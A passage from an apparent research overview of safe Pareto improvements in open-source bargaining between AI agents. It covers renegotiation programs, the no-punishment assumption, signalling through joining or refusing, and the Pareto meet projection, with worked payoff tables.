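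Suppose player 1 thinks player 2 is equally likely to submit the conceding program and "always slot 2". Player 1 then expects 1.5 from "always slot 1" and 0 from that program's renegotiation version. Player 1 can't get more than 1 from any other program, because player 2 picks slot 2 against all of them. So player 1 strictly prefers not to join the SPI, even though the SPI could never leave either player worse off if both joined.

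The conceding program penalises renegotiation unintentionally, because it checks for one exact piece of code. A small repair would be to make it yield to "always slot 1" whether that code stands alone or serves as the default of a renegotiation program. The repaired program still fits the original story about the missed meeting, and player 1 no longer loses anything by adding the clause. The table gives player 1's payoff against several programs that player 2 might submit, assuming that player 1's renegotiation function moves clashes to slot 3.

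| Player 2's program | "Always slot 1" | Its renegotiation version |
|---|---|---|
| Conceding program, repaired | 3 | 3 |
| "Always slot 2" | 0 | 0 |
| "Always slot 2" with a clause that moves clashes to slot 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "Always slot 2" with a clause that moves clashes to slot 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Conceding program, as first written | 3 | 0 |

Without the last row, the right-hand column is never worse than the middle one. With it, player 1 has to weigh the last two rows against each other. If player 1 assigns probability m to the matching clause and s to the program that punishes, adding the clause changes its expected payoff by m − 3s, so it gains if a match is more than three times as likely as punishment. For example, if the chance of a match is 30%, player 1 gains as long as the chance of punishment is below 10%. Player 1 therefore doesn't need to be certain that it won't be punished in this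 game, but the general result requires that certainty because the loss in another game could be far larger than the gain.

Player 1's own program can also make part 2 fail. Suppose player 1 believes that only soft counterparts renegotiate, so it writes a program that picks slot 1 against renegotiation programs and slot 2 against everything else. If player 2 submits a renegotiation program whose default is "always slot 1", they meet at slot 1 and player 1 gets 3. If player 1 now adds the clause, step 2 runs its program against the bare default "always slot 1". Its program finds no clause in that default and picks slot 2, and the players settle for slot 3, which earns player 1 only 1. This failure is less worrying than the other, because player 1 can correct it alone. A default that checks directly for "always slot 1" would get it 3 again.

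### Why punishing should gain nothing

DiGiovanni and colleagues find it implausible that a counterpart would respond differently to a renegotiation program than to the original program when both act the same way toward it. Against a program without the clause, R₁ returns exactly what p₁ returns. It holds to slot 1 just as firmly, so a player 2 that would yield to p₁ has the same reason to yield to R₁. Yielding gives player 2 a payoff of 1 from meeting at slot 1, while refusing gives it 0 from the clash. Similar reasoning supports part 2. Against p₁, R₂ returns the same action as p₂, so p₁ gains nothing by responding to them differently.

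Moral hazard seems to give player 2 a better reason to discriminate, but only if player 2 would still get the fallback outcome. The fallback makes clashes with participants less harmful to player 2, so player 2 may demand more from them. In the agenda, DiGiovanni considers an agent A that offers B the fallback only if B doesn't bargain harder against agents that use SPIs. A shouldn't expect B to bargain harder, since B would then lose the fallback that made harder bargaining attractive.

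Algorithm 1 imposes this condition through step 2. To get the fallback, player 2 must submit a program that fits the template, and within the template its default reads only p₁, not R₁. The default's demand therefore can't depend on whether player 1 is a participant. If player 2 instead submitted a program that demands more when it finds the clause, that program wouldn't fit the template, so R₁ would play its default and player 2 would lose as much from a clash as it would without the fallback.

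*Individually Incentivized Safe Pareto Improvements in Open-Source Bargaining* gives an informal version of the argument, using the two countries that may go to war over a territory worth 100 units. Each country commits to replacing war with some better outcome if the other names the same one, and to bargaining the same way whether or not the replacement is in force. The replacement then makes no difference if they reach an agreement, and both gain from it if they don't. The paper adds that the second commitment can be weaker. A country can make its agreement to the replacement conditional on its counterpart also bargaining as before. It must then believe that a counterpart that doesn't make the same conditional agreement will bargain just as it would have if nobody had proposed a replacement. This belief is the no-punishment assumption in another form.

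The argument shows that player 2 gains nothing by punishing a participant it expects to meet, but it is less convincing about participants player 2 doesn't expect. Player 2 writes its program before it sees player 1's, so it has a reason to treat R₁ sensibly only if it thinks R₁ is possible. Someone who had never heard of renegotiation could easily write the conceding program in its original form and expect to lose nothing by it. Accidental punishment is therefore most likely when renegotiation is new, which is also when a player is least likely to meet a matching clause. The argument also assumes that player 2 examines what R₁ would do, rather than reacting to a cruder sign such as whether player 1 uses SPIs.

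The researchers have become more cautious about such assumptions. In 2024, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* described its requirements for players' beliefs as mild. *Update for readers*, the July 2026 version of the post, calls them "arguably strong". The only specific flaw it reports is in the argument for a more elaborate kind of renegotiation program. But it also no longer calls the assumption at issue here "mild", namely that ordinary programs respond to a renegotiation program as they would to its default.

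### Programs chosen at the same time

Proposition 2 needs no separate condition to stop participants from raising their demands in response to each other. DiGiovanni points out that the SPI from Proposition 1 satisfies participation independence whatever programs the players start from. The players choose independently, so player 1 would have built its program on the same p₁ even if player 2 had submitted p₂ instead of R₂. The clause also leaves the demand in p₁ unchanged.

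However, a program chosen in advance can still respond to what it reads. Player 2 could choose a program that demands slot 2 from participants and yields to everyone else, so Proposition 2 also relies on the no-punishment assumption. If player 2 could read player 1's program before choosing its own, participation independence would not follow automatically either.

### How strong the preference is

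In Proposition 2, DiGiovanni and colleagues show that a player whose beliefs meet the no-punishment assumption can add the renegotiation clause to any program that is best by those beliefs without expecting to do worse. This is a stronger result than showing that renegotiation can occur in some equilibrium. It holds whether player 1 thinks its counterpart will almost certainly yield or almost certainly stand firm, and even if player 1 is quite wrong.

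A player can add a renegotiation clause without expecting its counterpart to have a matching program, unlike a principal in Oesterheld and Conitzer's equilibrium. The clause helps only if both players have it, but if the counterpart has none, the player's program plays the default.

However, each player only weakly prefers to add the clause. In the Scheduling Game with unconditional demands, a player that adds the clause alone gets 0, the same as without it. It is therefore also an equilibrium for both players to leave the clause out, in which case they miss the meeting. Similarly, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the program that cooperates only with its own copy does better than "always defect" only against that copy. It does equally well against programs that always cooperate or always defect.

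DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore assume that a player who expects the same payoff from a renegotiation program and an ordinary one always chooses the renegotiation program, because players plausibly prefer strategies that give them more chances to coordinate. Without this tie-breaking rule, Proposition 2 shows only that players have no reason to leave the clause out, not that they will include it.

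The rule is needed only if player 1 is certain that no clause would raise its payoff. In the equilibrium from which Proposition 2 starts, player 1 could have submitted R₁ but found p₁ at least as good. The proof shows that R₁ is also at least as good as p₁, so player 1 must be indifferent between them, whichever renegotiation function it might have used. If it thought there was even a 1% chance of facing a counterpart that would otherwise clash with it but would renegotiate to slot 3, it could gain 0.01 on average by using the same renegotiation function as that counterpart, and it would no longer be indifferent.

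So the rule decides only cases in which a player sees no possible benefit from renegotiating. Such a player will leave the clause out if writing or checking it takes any effort, or if including it carries even the slightest risk of punishment. A player who expects to meet a few willing counterparts strictly prefers to include the clause and would accept some effort or risk to do so. The theorem is therefore more persuasive about whether renegotiation would persist among agents that already expect some of it than about how it would begin among agents that expect none.

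Proposition 2 also keeps beliefs fixed. A player with given beliefs can safely add the clause to whatever program it was going to submit, but those beliefs may change once players expect each other to renegotiate. Suppose player 1 becomes sure that player 2 will renegotiate clashes to slot 3, and thinks player 2's default will yield with probability q. Insisting on slot 1 then earns player 1 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q, while giving way to slot 2 earns 1. Player 1 will therefore insist if q is above zero, whereas without renegotiation q had to be above one third.

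If q is 20%, for example, player 1 would have given way before, and player 2 would have got a payoff of 3 by insisting on slot 2. Now player 1 insists as well, they meet at slot 3, and player 2 gets only 1. Foreknowledge independence fails here, but Proposition 2 does not require it.

Proposition 2 also doesn't specify which renegotiation function a player should choose. It holds for any function because a player whose proposal doesn't match its counterpart's does no worse than it would without a renegotiation clause. Under its assumptions, player 1 could use a function that turns every clash into a meeting at slot 1, while player 2 uses one that turns every clash into a meeting at slot 2. Both players would then take part in renegotiation, but because their proposals differ, their programs would return the original demands and the meeting still wouldn't take place. DiGiovanni and colleagues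 suggest that each player might consider slot 3 fair enough for both to accept, but a player who expects its counterpart to accept something better for itself has a reason to propose that instead.

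## What joining or refusing tells the other side

An agent's willingness to take part may reveal something that changes how its counterpart treats it. People who propose settling a lawsuit risk seeming to doubt their own case. Similarly, an agent that asks for a safer form of conflict may seem afraid of the dangerous form, while one that refuses may win more concessions by seeming unafraid. A 2026 post from the Center on Long-Term Risk lists signalling aggressiveness as one reason an agent might expect better consequences from opting out.

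Joining could instead mark an agent as aggressive. Agents that plan to make high demands expect many clashes, so they may be especially keen to make clashes less harmful. Insurers have a similar worry, that the customers keenest to buy cover are the ones who expect accidents. A counterpart that sees an agent join might therefore prepare for a fight or refuse to deal.

If nobody changes their demands, an agent's gain from an SPI is the chance of a clash multiplied by how much less the clash hurts. Aggressive agents clash more often, but timid ones may suffer more from each clash. Either type could gain more, so what a counterpart should infer from an agent's decision to join depends on the case.

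### A refusal that reveals strength

Suppose that A and B have 100 units to divide, and that B sees whether A has joined an SPI before B makes its demand. A may be tough or soft, and only A knows which. B is always willing to join.

| | Tough A | Soft A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | 30 | −40 | −20 |
| Fallback under the SPI | 35 | 0 | −10 |

Half of all Bs are hardliners, whose demand is so extreme that both types of A refuse it. The rest are moderates, who demand 50 or 80. Both types of A accept a demand for 50, but only soft A accepts a demand for 80, which leaves it 20.

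Suppose a moderate B thinks A is tough with probability t. If failure means a fight, asking for 80 is worth 80 − 100t to B on average, so B asks for 80 when t is below 30% and for 50 otherwise. If failure means the fallback, the threshold rises to one third. In the cases below, t is never between 30% and one third, so replacing the fight with the fallback never leads B to raise its demand.

Now suppose that 20% of As are tough. The table gives A's average payoff, counting both hardliners and moderates.

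| A's choice | What a moderate B does | Tough A | Soft A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joins | Learns nothing, asks for 80 | 35 | 10 |
| Refuses | Learns nothing, asks for 80 | 30 | −10 |
| Refuses | Concludes that A is tough, asks for 50 | 40 | 5 |

If B learns nothing from A's choice, both types of A prefer to join. But if B takes a refusal as proof of toughness, tough A does better by refusing, because it gets 40 instead of 35. Soft A still prefers to join. It would like a moderate B to think it tough, but it would lose too much in a real fight with a hardliner. Only tough As refuse, so B's inference is correct. Tough As and hardliners therefore still fight real wars, although both would be better off with the fallback.

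The economists Peter Cramton and Thomas Palfrey studied this problem in *Ratifiable Mechanisms* (1995). A mechanism is a set of rules that determines an outcome from what the players do or report. The usual test of whether players will accept a new mechanism compares it with the status quo and holds their beliefs about each other fixed. Cramton and Palfrey add an earlier stage in which each player can veto the proposal. If someone does, they all play the status quo game, but the others may play it differently because of what they learned about that player from the veto.

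Their stricter test accounts for what the others could reasonably infer from a veto. Roughly, a proposal fails if some types of player would gain by vetoing it once the others conclude that exactly those types vetoed it. The SPI in the example passes the usual test, since 35 is more than 30 and 10 is more than −10. It fails the stricter one because only tough A gains from a veto that B attributes to tough A. Like the usual test, an SPI's guarantee leaves out any change in B's demand caused by A's refusal.

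The refusal is convincing only because soft A would lose so much by refusing. If hardliners made up less than about 43% of Bs, soft A would gain by passing as tough. Some soft As would then refuse too, and refusal would be weaker evidence of toughness. If there were no hardliners, soft A would never fight, so it would get nothing from the fallback. Only tough A would have a direct reason to join, so joining might suggest toughness.

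### Two patterns that sustain themselves

The proportion of tough agents also matters. Suppose half of all As are tough, so a moderate B asks for 50 if it learns nothing. If both types of A join, tough A averages 42.5 and soft A 25. Refusing is worth at most 40 to tough A and 5 to soft A, even if B takes the refusal as proof of toughness. Neither type can gain by refusing, so the SPI now passes Cramton and Palfrey's test.

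But the agents could also settle into a pattern in which only soft As join. A moderate B then asks for 80 from As that join and 50 from As that refuse. Tough A gets 40 by refusing but would get only 35 by joining, because B would mistake it for soft. Soft A gets 10 by joining and would get 5 by refusing.

| Pattern | Tough A | Soft A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both types join | 42.5 | 25 | 20 |
| Only soft A joins | 40 | 10 | 25 |

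Both types of A do worse in the second pattern, but neither can leave it by changing its own choice. B does better because it can now infer from A's choice which type to press, so it has little reason to help them.

So with the same payoffs and types, joining may be harmless or a sign of weakness, depending on what agents already expect of each other. Early refusals could matter a good deal if later agents learn from them. In the 2027 plans, DiGiovanni lists path-dependent incentives as a risk to SPIs, though the example given is the timing of surrogate goals.

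An agent that bargains repeatedly also has to consider what each concession leads its present counterpart and others to expect. DiGiovanni notes that *A high-level model of AI bargaining* does not explicitly account for reputation, because only two agents interact at a time. Schelling's example of "salami tactics" is a child who has been told to stay out of the water. The child dangles its feet in it, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, and no single step seems different enough to object to. Similarly, an agent may worry that if it accepts an SPI on slightly poor terms, the next proposal will be slightly worse. It might refuse the first one to protect its reputation, even if it would gain from that SPI alone.

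### Counterparts that look only at coarse facts

If B can read A's program, B has much less to infer, because the program binds A and B can see whether A's default refuses a demand for 80. B learns nothing more from a renegotiation clause about how A will respond to that demand. A soft A could also submit a program that refuses 80, and B would have to take that refusal as seriously as a tough A's. The no-punishment assumption is plausible if B uses all this information.

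DiGiovanni credits the researchers James Faville and Lukas Finnveden with the objection that agents may not want such detailed information about a counterpart's program, because adapting to it invites higher demands. To avoid being exploited this way, B might commit to responding only to a coarse fact, such as whether A uses SPIs at all. B would then break the no-punishment assumption by treating "refuse 80" and "refuse 80, with a renegotiation clause" differently, even though both make the same demands.

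This B may have based its policy on the observation that participants are softer on average, rather than on any objection to SPIs. It would group a tough A that adds the clause with the soft participants, without reading the part of A's program that shows the difference.

One reply is that B would lose the fallback if it bargained harder against participants. B can take this into account without reading A's program, as long as it knows that participants usually withhold the fallback from counterparts that bargain harder against them.

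The reply works well if B bargains harder because the fallback has made failure less bad for B, and less well if B does so because it thinks participants are soft. Suppose that 20% of participants are tough and a moderate B can't tell which ones. Asking them for 80 earns B 62 on average with the fallback and 60 without it, while asking for 50 earns 50, so B asks for 80 either way. Withdrawing the fallback changes B's demand only if between 30% and a third of participants are tough. If fewer are tough, B asks for 80 with or without the fallback, and if more are, B doesn't ask for 80 in either case.

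B also does worse because it can't tell tough participants from soft ones. If it could, it would ask the tough ones for 50 and the soft ones for 80, and average 74. Knowing only that they participate, it averages at most 62. B therefore has a reason to find out more unless it expects to lose at least 12 units because A exploits its willingness to look. In a high-stakes bargain where a mistake means war, B could gain a great deal from knowing more, but could also lose a great deal from being exploited.

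B might do better to verify only that A's clause leaves A's demands unchanged, without learning what those demands are. Trusted software could read A's whole program and report only that fact. B then couldn't adapt to A's demands, and A would have no new reason to demand more. The check would show that the clause hasn't made A softer, but it wouldn't rule out that soft agents are more likely to add such a clause.

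To remove that last source of information, A's decision must not depend on its type. If A's developers decide before they know whether A will be tough or soft, B can't learn its type from their decision. With 20% of As tough, joining is then worth 0.2 × 35 + 0.8 × 10 = 15 on average, and refusing is worth 0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 10 = −2. Developers who would refuse if they knew A was tough would therefore join at this earlier stage. Counterparts would also learn little from a clause that nearly all AI systems carry, since both tough and soft systems would have it. The difficulty is greatest for the first adopters, because their choice is unusual and counterparts are likely to look for a reason behind it.

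In the agenda, DiGiovanni leaves open how far the results on individual incentives still hold given the objection. The agenda also raises a more speculative possibility, the opposite of coarse information, in which advanced AI systems might condition their commitments not only on a counterpart's commitment but also on the beliefs or decision theory that led to it. B could then respond to A's reasons for adding a clause even if the clause did not change A's demands. A participant that joined out of fear would have to worry that B could detect the fear, while one that joined because its developers always include the clause would have less reason to worry.

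Signalling also complicates one of the tests DiGiovanni plans for current models. The tests are meant to catch models that refuse SPIs because they reason badly about other parties' incentives, rather than for legitimate reasons. A model that says "joining would make us look weak" might be repeating a cliché about negotiation, or it might be in the position of tough A, for whom refusing is better. To tell which, a grader would need to know what counterparts can observe and what they already believe about agents that refuse.

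### Proving toughness without refusing

Tough A refuses only because it has no better way to show that it is tough. If it could join and also prove its toughness, a moderate B would ask it for 50, and the fallback would still replace a fight with a hardliner. Tough A would average 42.5, more than the 40 it gets by refusing. Soft A would get 10, as it does when only soft agents join. Reliable disclosure would therefore remove the reason to refuse in both versions of the example.

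But proof may reveal more than A intends. To demonstrate that it can bear a war, a country might have to show where its forces are, and a hardliner could use that information in the fighting. If disclosure lowers tough A's average payoff by more than 2.5 units, tough A goes back to refusing. Simulated conflict raises the same problem, because a simulator needs accurate information about both sides' strength, which either side may hesitate to supply.

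DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) address this problem in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*. In their model, an agent can commit to reveal its private information only if its counterpart has made a suitable commitment. In the example, tough A could commit to reveal its strength only if B's program binds B not to exploit that information. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem that gives conditions under which agents can reach outcomes that are efficient given everyone's actual private information, without a mediator. They also show how programs could carry out such commitments in an approximate equilibrium, where no player can gain more than a small amount by switching.

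The theorem shows that efficient cooperation is possible in equilibrium, but not that agents will expect each other to play that equilibrium. The work on renegotiation is meant to avoid assuming that they will. If A is tough and doubts that B will make the required commitment, A may still prefer to refuse the SPI. If the disclosure commitments don't match, A keeps its secret and B still has to draw conclusions from A's decision to join.

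The proof that each agent can add a renegotiation clause without expecting to lose assumes that all players know the payoffs. Nobody appears to have published a version for agents with private information that holds under each agent's own beliefs. Such a proof would have to cover agents that decide after learning their own type, and allow B to revise its beliefs when A joins or refuses. In the example with 20% tough agents and no means of disclosure, private information reverses tough A's decision. DiGiovanni expects private information to make no qualitative difference to what the bargaining model implies for SPIs. That may be right where agents can easily disclose what matters, or where developers decide early whether their agents will join.

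## Disagreement over which improvement to adopt

In the Scheduling Game, player 1 would rather move a missed meeting to slot 1 than to slot 3, and player 2 would rather move it to slot 2. If, after a clash, player 1 proposes only (3, 1) and player 2 only (1, 3), the basic renegotiation program (Algorithm 1) finds no match and leaves them at (0, 0).

Each player names a slot to fall back on. They meet there if they name the same one and get nothing otherwise, so the payoffs for each pair of proposals are the same as in the original game. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. They illustrate it by giving each commission in the Demand Game an extra action, DL′, which works like DL except that if both commissions choose it, Aliceland annexes the desert peacefully. The parliaments can now replace war with (DL, DL), which is worth 1 to each country, or with (DL′, DL′), which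 Aliceland prefers and Bobbesia doesn't. If each parliament insists on its favourite, neither SPI takes effect and the countries may still go to war.

Players can also disagree over which lottery or token game to adopt. Two countries might both want to replace a war with a lottery, but *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that one may accept only the odds it would have had in the war, while the other accepts only even odds. In Chicken with Concede, the players have 2 extra units to share, because the highest total payoff is 8 and no default outcome totals more than 6. They could add both units to each of player 1's payoffs and leave player 2's unchanged, or do the reverse. Either token game is isomorphic to Chicken and makes nobody worse off. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give linear programs that find the best token game for a stated objective,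 but the best game depends on whether the objective gives more weight to player 1's gains or player 2's, so the players would first have to agree on an objective.

Sometimes a player can't tell which SPI it prefers. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine one SPI that mostly improves the outcome in which both armies attack, and another that mostly improves the other three outcomes. To choose between them, a parliament needs to forecast how likely it is that both armies will attack.

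They suggest two ways to resolve the disagreement. In a symmetric game, a symmetric SPI may stand out as the natural choice. Alternatively, a player can be "dove-ish" and accept whatever SPI the others demand, as long as no further safe improvement on it exists. In bargaining problems, such SPIs usually remove the worst conflict, so even a player with no say in the choice gains. But a player that always goes along gives up any chance of getting the SPI it prefers, and if every player goes along, someone still has to propose one. DiGiovanni and colleagues look for a less demanding kind of willingness to accept certain improvements, one that leaves no player worse off by its own estimate and still lets the players agree.

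### Announcing several outcomes at once

Each player could announce a set of outcomes it would accept instead of proposing a single outcome. If the sets overlap, a selection function, sel, picks an outcome from the overlap. If they don't, the default stands. Given a set of outcomes, sel returns one that is efficient within that set, meaning that no other outcome in the set is a strict Pareto improvement on it.

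From here on, the players can also use lotteries. For example, a coin toss between slot 1 and slot 3 gives them (2, 1) on average. The efficient outcomes now include slot 1, slot 2 and every lottery between them, such as a coin toss, which gives (2, 2) on average.

DiGiovanni and colleagues give an example in which player 1 thinks that (1, 3) is probably the only efficient outcome player 2 will accept, but that player 2 may also accept (3, 1). To keep its chance of getting 3, player 1 includes (3, 1) in its set. It also includes every improvement on the clash that is worse than (3, 1) for one player and no better for the other. These extra outcomes can't hurt player 1 in this example. If player 2 accepts (3, 1), that outcome improves on everything else in the overlap, so sel has to return it. If player 2 doesn't, the sets may still overlap at an outcome like slot 3, which gives player 1 a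 payoff of 1 instead of 0.

### Why the sets have to depend on the counterpart

Adding an outcome is less safe when the overlap may then have no member that is best for both players, because sel then has to choose among the members. The following example has the same structure as another in the paper, but its numbers are invented. Player 1 accepts slot 1 and also a lottery with an 80% chance of slot 1 and a 20% chance of no meeting, which is worth (2.4, 0.8). Player 1 includes the lottery because some counterparts will agree to an unequal deal only if the side that gains from it gives something up.

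Player 2 may be strict, accepting slot 2 and slot 3, or flexible, accepting the lottery as well. Player 1 is considering whether to add slot 3 to its own set. The table gives both players' payoffs, assuming that sel picks slot 3 when the options are slot 3 and the lottery.

| Player 1's set | Against a strict player 2 | Against a flexible player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 and the lottery | 0, 0 | 2.4, 0.8 |
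| Slot 3 added against everyone | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Slot 3 added only against a strict player 2 | 1, 1 | 2.4, 0.8 |

Against a flexible counterpart, adding slot 3 lowers player 1's payoff by 1.4 units. Neither slot 3 nor the lottery is a Pareto improvement on the other, so the definition of sel allows it to return either. If player 1 had to announce the same set to everyone, it would add slot 3 only if it believed the chance of a strict counterpart was above 7/12. If it expected a flexible counterpart, it would leave slot 3 out, and would then miss the meeting if the counterpart was strict.

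Player 1 avoids the dilemma if its set can depend on player 2's program. It can then include slot 3 when player 2 is strict, since the players would otherwise clash, and leave it out when player 2 is flexible. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore make each player's set a function of the default outcome and the other player's set function. They call the result conditional set-valued renegotiation.

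### How the programs reach an outcome

Algorithm 2 sets out the full procedure. Let N₁ and N₂ be the players' set functions. Whatever the inputs, each must return only outcomes that are at least as good as the default outcome for both players. Player 1's program begins as in Algorithm 1. It plays its default unless player 2's program follows the same template, in which case it runs the two defaults against each other to get the default outcome â. It then takes three further steps:

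1. It computes both sets, N₁(N₂, â) and N₂(N₁, â), and takes their overlap.
2. If the overlap isn't empty, it replaces â with the outcome that sel picks from the overlap.
3. It returns player 1's action in â.

Player 2's program does the same, so both reach the same outcome. The only difference from Algorithm 1 is that this procedure looks for an overlap between two sets instead of a match between two proposals. DiGiovanni notes in the agenda that this version satisfies participation independence for the same reasons as the simpler one.

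If player 2 is the strict one from the table and both defaults are unconditional demands, the defaults give (0, 0). Because N₂ accepts only slots 2 and 3, N₁ returns slot 1, the lottery and slot 3. The only overlap is slot 3, so sel picks it and both players end up there.

Algorithm 2 doesn't specify what a player should put in its set. One player could announce only (3, 1) and the other only (1, 3), and they would still get (0, 0). The remaining problem is to find outcomes that each player has a reason to include.

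### The worst efficient outcome

The Pareto meet minimum (PMM) supplies a common reference point. Let E be the set of efficient outcomes in the game. Player i's PMM payoff is the least it gets in any of them:

mᵢ = the minimum of uᵢ(a) over all a in E.

The PMM is the pair (m₁, m₂). In the Scheduling Game, player 1's worst efficient outcome is slot 2, where it gets 1, and player 2's is slot 1, where it also gets 1. The PMM is therefore (1, 1), the payoffs from meeting at slot 3.

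A player's PMM payoff is what it would get from the efficient deal its counterpart likes most. So a player at (1, 1) is no worse off than if it had given in. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* describes the same point geometrically, as the best one from which either player could move to its favourite outcome without lowering the other's payoff. For example, moving from (1, 1) to slot 1 gives player 1 two more units without changing player 2's payoff.

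The idea goes back to the economist Matthew Rabin, who studied players that talk before a game. He showed that in bargaining problems, such players get at least their PMM payoffs if they know each other's strategies. This guarantee fails under a weaker condition, closer to subjective equilibrium, that allows mistaken beliefs. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a procedure for agents with different ideas of fairness, which also gives them their PMM payoffs if they all use it. He did not prove that each agent would choose to use it, and DiGiovanni and colleagues set out to give a proof of that kind.

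How much protection the PMM offers depends on the game. It takes account of every efficient outcome, including ones that no sensible player would bring about. In the full Demand Game, a country that sends its army against an unarmed neighbour gets 5 and leaves the neighbour with −5. This outcome is efficient because no other gives a country as much as 5, so the PMM is (−5, −5). That is lower than the −3 each country gets from war, so guaranteeing the PMM would protect neither country from war. If the game contained only the two military actions, the PMM would be (0, 0), and the guarantee would rule out an outcome as bad as war. The guarantee is most useful when both sides would rather accept any efficient deal than fight. The 2024 post gives the example of two nuclear powers that would each rather yield to any demand than face annihilation.

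### Projecting an outcome onto the minimum

A player can't simply announce the PMM in every case, because its program may already be getting it something better, as player 1's did against a flexible counterpart. It needs a rule that takes account of the outcome it would otherwise reach. The Pareto meet projection (PMP) is such a rule. For player i with counterpart j, PMPᵢ(a) is the set of all outcomes x for which

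uᵢ(x) ≥ max(mᵢ, uᵢ(a)) and uⱼ(x) = max(mⱼ, uⱼ(a)).

Player i gets at least its PMM payoff and at least what it got from a. The counterpart's payoff rises to its own PMM payoff if it was lower, and otherwise stays the same.

From a clash at (0, 0), player 1's PMP contains the outcomes that give player 2 exactly 1 and player 1 at least 1. These run from (1, 1), a meeting at slot 3, to (3, 1), a meeting at slot 1. The outcomes in between are lotteries over the two slots. Player 2's PMP runs from (1, 1) to (1, 3), so the two sets share only (1, 1). The table includes two other starting points.

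| Outcome reached so far | Player 1's PMP | Player 2's PMP | Where they meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (1, 1) to (3, 1) | (1, 1) to (1, 3) | 1, 1 |
| 2.4, 0.8 | (2.4, 1) to (3, 1) | (2.4, 1) to (2.4, 1.6) | 2.4, 1 |
| 1.5, 1.5 | (1.5, 1.5) to (2.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.5) to (1.5, 2.5) | 1.5, 1.5 |

Player 1's PMP always fixes player 2's payoff at max(m₂, u₂(a)), and player 2's PMP always fixes player 1's payoff at max(m₁, u₁(a)), so an outcome in both must have exactly those payoffs. A player who was below their PMM payoff rises to it, and neither player loses anything. If both players already had their PMM payoffs, as in the last row, the projections meet at those payoffs.

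The agents may need lotteries to reach the meeting point, because it may not be among the outcomes in the payoff table. Every outcome of ordinary Chicken except the crash is efficient, so the PMM is (1, 1), but no pair of actions gives both drivers 1. Without lotteries, player 1's projection of a crash would contain only (5, 1) and player 2's only (1, 5), so the two projections would not overlap. With lotteries, the drivers can reach (1, 1) by agreeing to crash with probability 1/6 and both swerve otherwise. This agreement would be odd, but it is 10 units better for each driver than a certain crash.

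### Why each player would add its projection

DiGiovanni and colleagues define the PMP-extension of a program as the same program with a larger announced set. Against each counterpart, player 1 finds the outcome a that its original program would have reached and adds PMP₁(a) to the set it announces to that counterpart.

With the strict player 2 above, player 1's original set leads to (0, 0), so player 1 adds every outcome from (1, 1) to (3, 1), including slot 3, which player 2 accepts. With the flexible player 2, player 1 already gets (2.4, 0.8), so it adds only the outcomes from (2.4, 1) to (3, 1). If player 2 has extended its set too, they settle on (2.4, 1), which they can reach with a 70% chance of slot 1 and a 30% chance of slot 3. Player 1 still gets 2.4, and player 2 gains 0.2.

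DiGiovanni and colleagues need three conditions to show that a player never expects to lose by extending its program. One is that the selection function, sel, is transitive. Suppose sel picks x from a set, and someone then adds outcomes that are all at least as good as x for both players. A transitive function must now pick something at least as good as x for both. Without transitivity, sel might pick (2, 1) from a set that contains only (2, 1) and (1, 2), then switch to (1, 2) when player 1 adds (2.5, 1). The outcome (1, 2) is still efficient within the larger set, but player 1 would lose a unit by offering an improvement. A function is transitive if it always picks the highest outcome on one fixed ranking that puts every Pareto improvement above what it improves on. The highest outcome in the larger set is then either x or one of the additions.

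The other two conditions make up Assumption 8, which plays the part that the no-punishment assumption played for Algorithm 1:

- **Assumption 8(i):** If a program doesn't follow Algorithm 2, and a player would use it or considers it possible, it responds to any Algorithm 2 program as it would respond to that program's default.
- **Assumption 8(ii):** If player 1 extends its program, the only change in player 2's set is that it may gain outcomes from player 1's PMP.

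In symbols, let N₁⁺ be player 1's extended set function. The second part requires that, for every program player 1 thinks player 2 might submit and every outcome â,

N₂(N₁⁺, â) = N₂(N₁, â) ∪ V, where V contains only outcomes from PMP₁(a).

V may be empty, but player 2 must not withdraw anything it would have accepted before. As with the earlier assumption, the player has to be certain of this.

Theorem 3 applies to any transitive selection function, any game in which every PMP contains at least one outcome, and any beliefs that satisfy Assumption 8. If a subjective equilibrium gives some player less than its PMM payoff, replacing every player's program with its PMP-extension produces another subjective equilibrium with the same beliefs, in which every player gets at least its PMM payoff.

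The proof first treats every program as an instance of Algorithm 2. This is possible because a program without the procedure behaves like one that has it and always announces an empty set, and 8(i) ensures that counterparts' programs don't break this equivalence. Now fix a program x₂ that player 1 thinks player 2 might submit. Let p₁ be player 1's original program, p₁⁺ its extension, and a the outcome that p₁ reaches against x₂.

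If player 2's set contains none of the outcomes that player 1 adds, the overlap stays the same by 8(ii), and so does the result. If it does contain some of them, what happens depends on whether the players had an agreement before. If they had none, the overlap now consists entirely of outcomes from PMP₁(a), and all of these give player 1 at least as much as a. If they had already agreed on a, the overlap grows only by outcomes that are at least as good as a for both players, and a transitive function then returns something at least as good as a for both. In every case,

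U₁(p₁⁺, x₂) ≥ U₁(p₁, x₂).

As with Algorithm 1, the inequality therefore also holds on average, and the same argument works for player 2.

The extended programs bring both players up to at least their PMM payoffs. Suppose the original programs agree on a, which gives some player less than its PMM payoff, and each player adds its own projection of a. Both sets now contain the outcome where the projections meet, which is a strict improvement on a. This makes a inefficient within the overlap, along with any outcome that has the same payoffs, so sel can't return them. Transitivity requires an outcome at least as good as a for both players, and nothing else in the old overlap qualifies. So sel must return one of the added outcomes, all of which give both players at least their PMM payoffs. If the original programs didn't agree on any outcome, only the added outcomes are available.

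### How far the argument reaches

The argument depends mainly on Assumption 8(ii), which DiGiovanni and colleagues defend by asking what player 2 could gain from a harsher response. Player 1 has added only outcomes that are at least as good as a for both players, and none that raises player 2 above its PMM payoff unless player 2 was already above it. For any fixed set of player 2's, then, the extension never gives player 2 more at player 1's expense, so player 2 has no obvious reason to withdraw outcomes that player 1 likes. It would have such a reason if player 1 had also added outcomes that player 2 prefers to the PMP. DiGiovanni now thinks that Algorithm 2 needs reworking because its unconditional offer invites exploitation.

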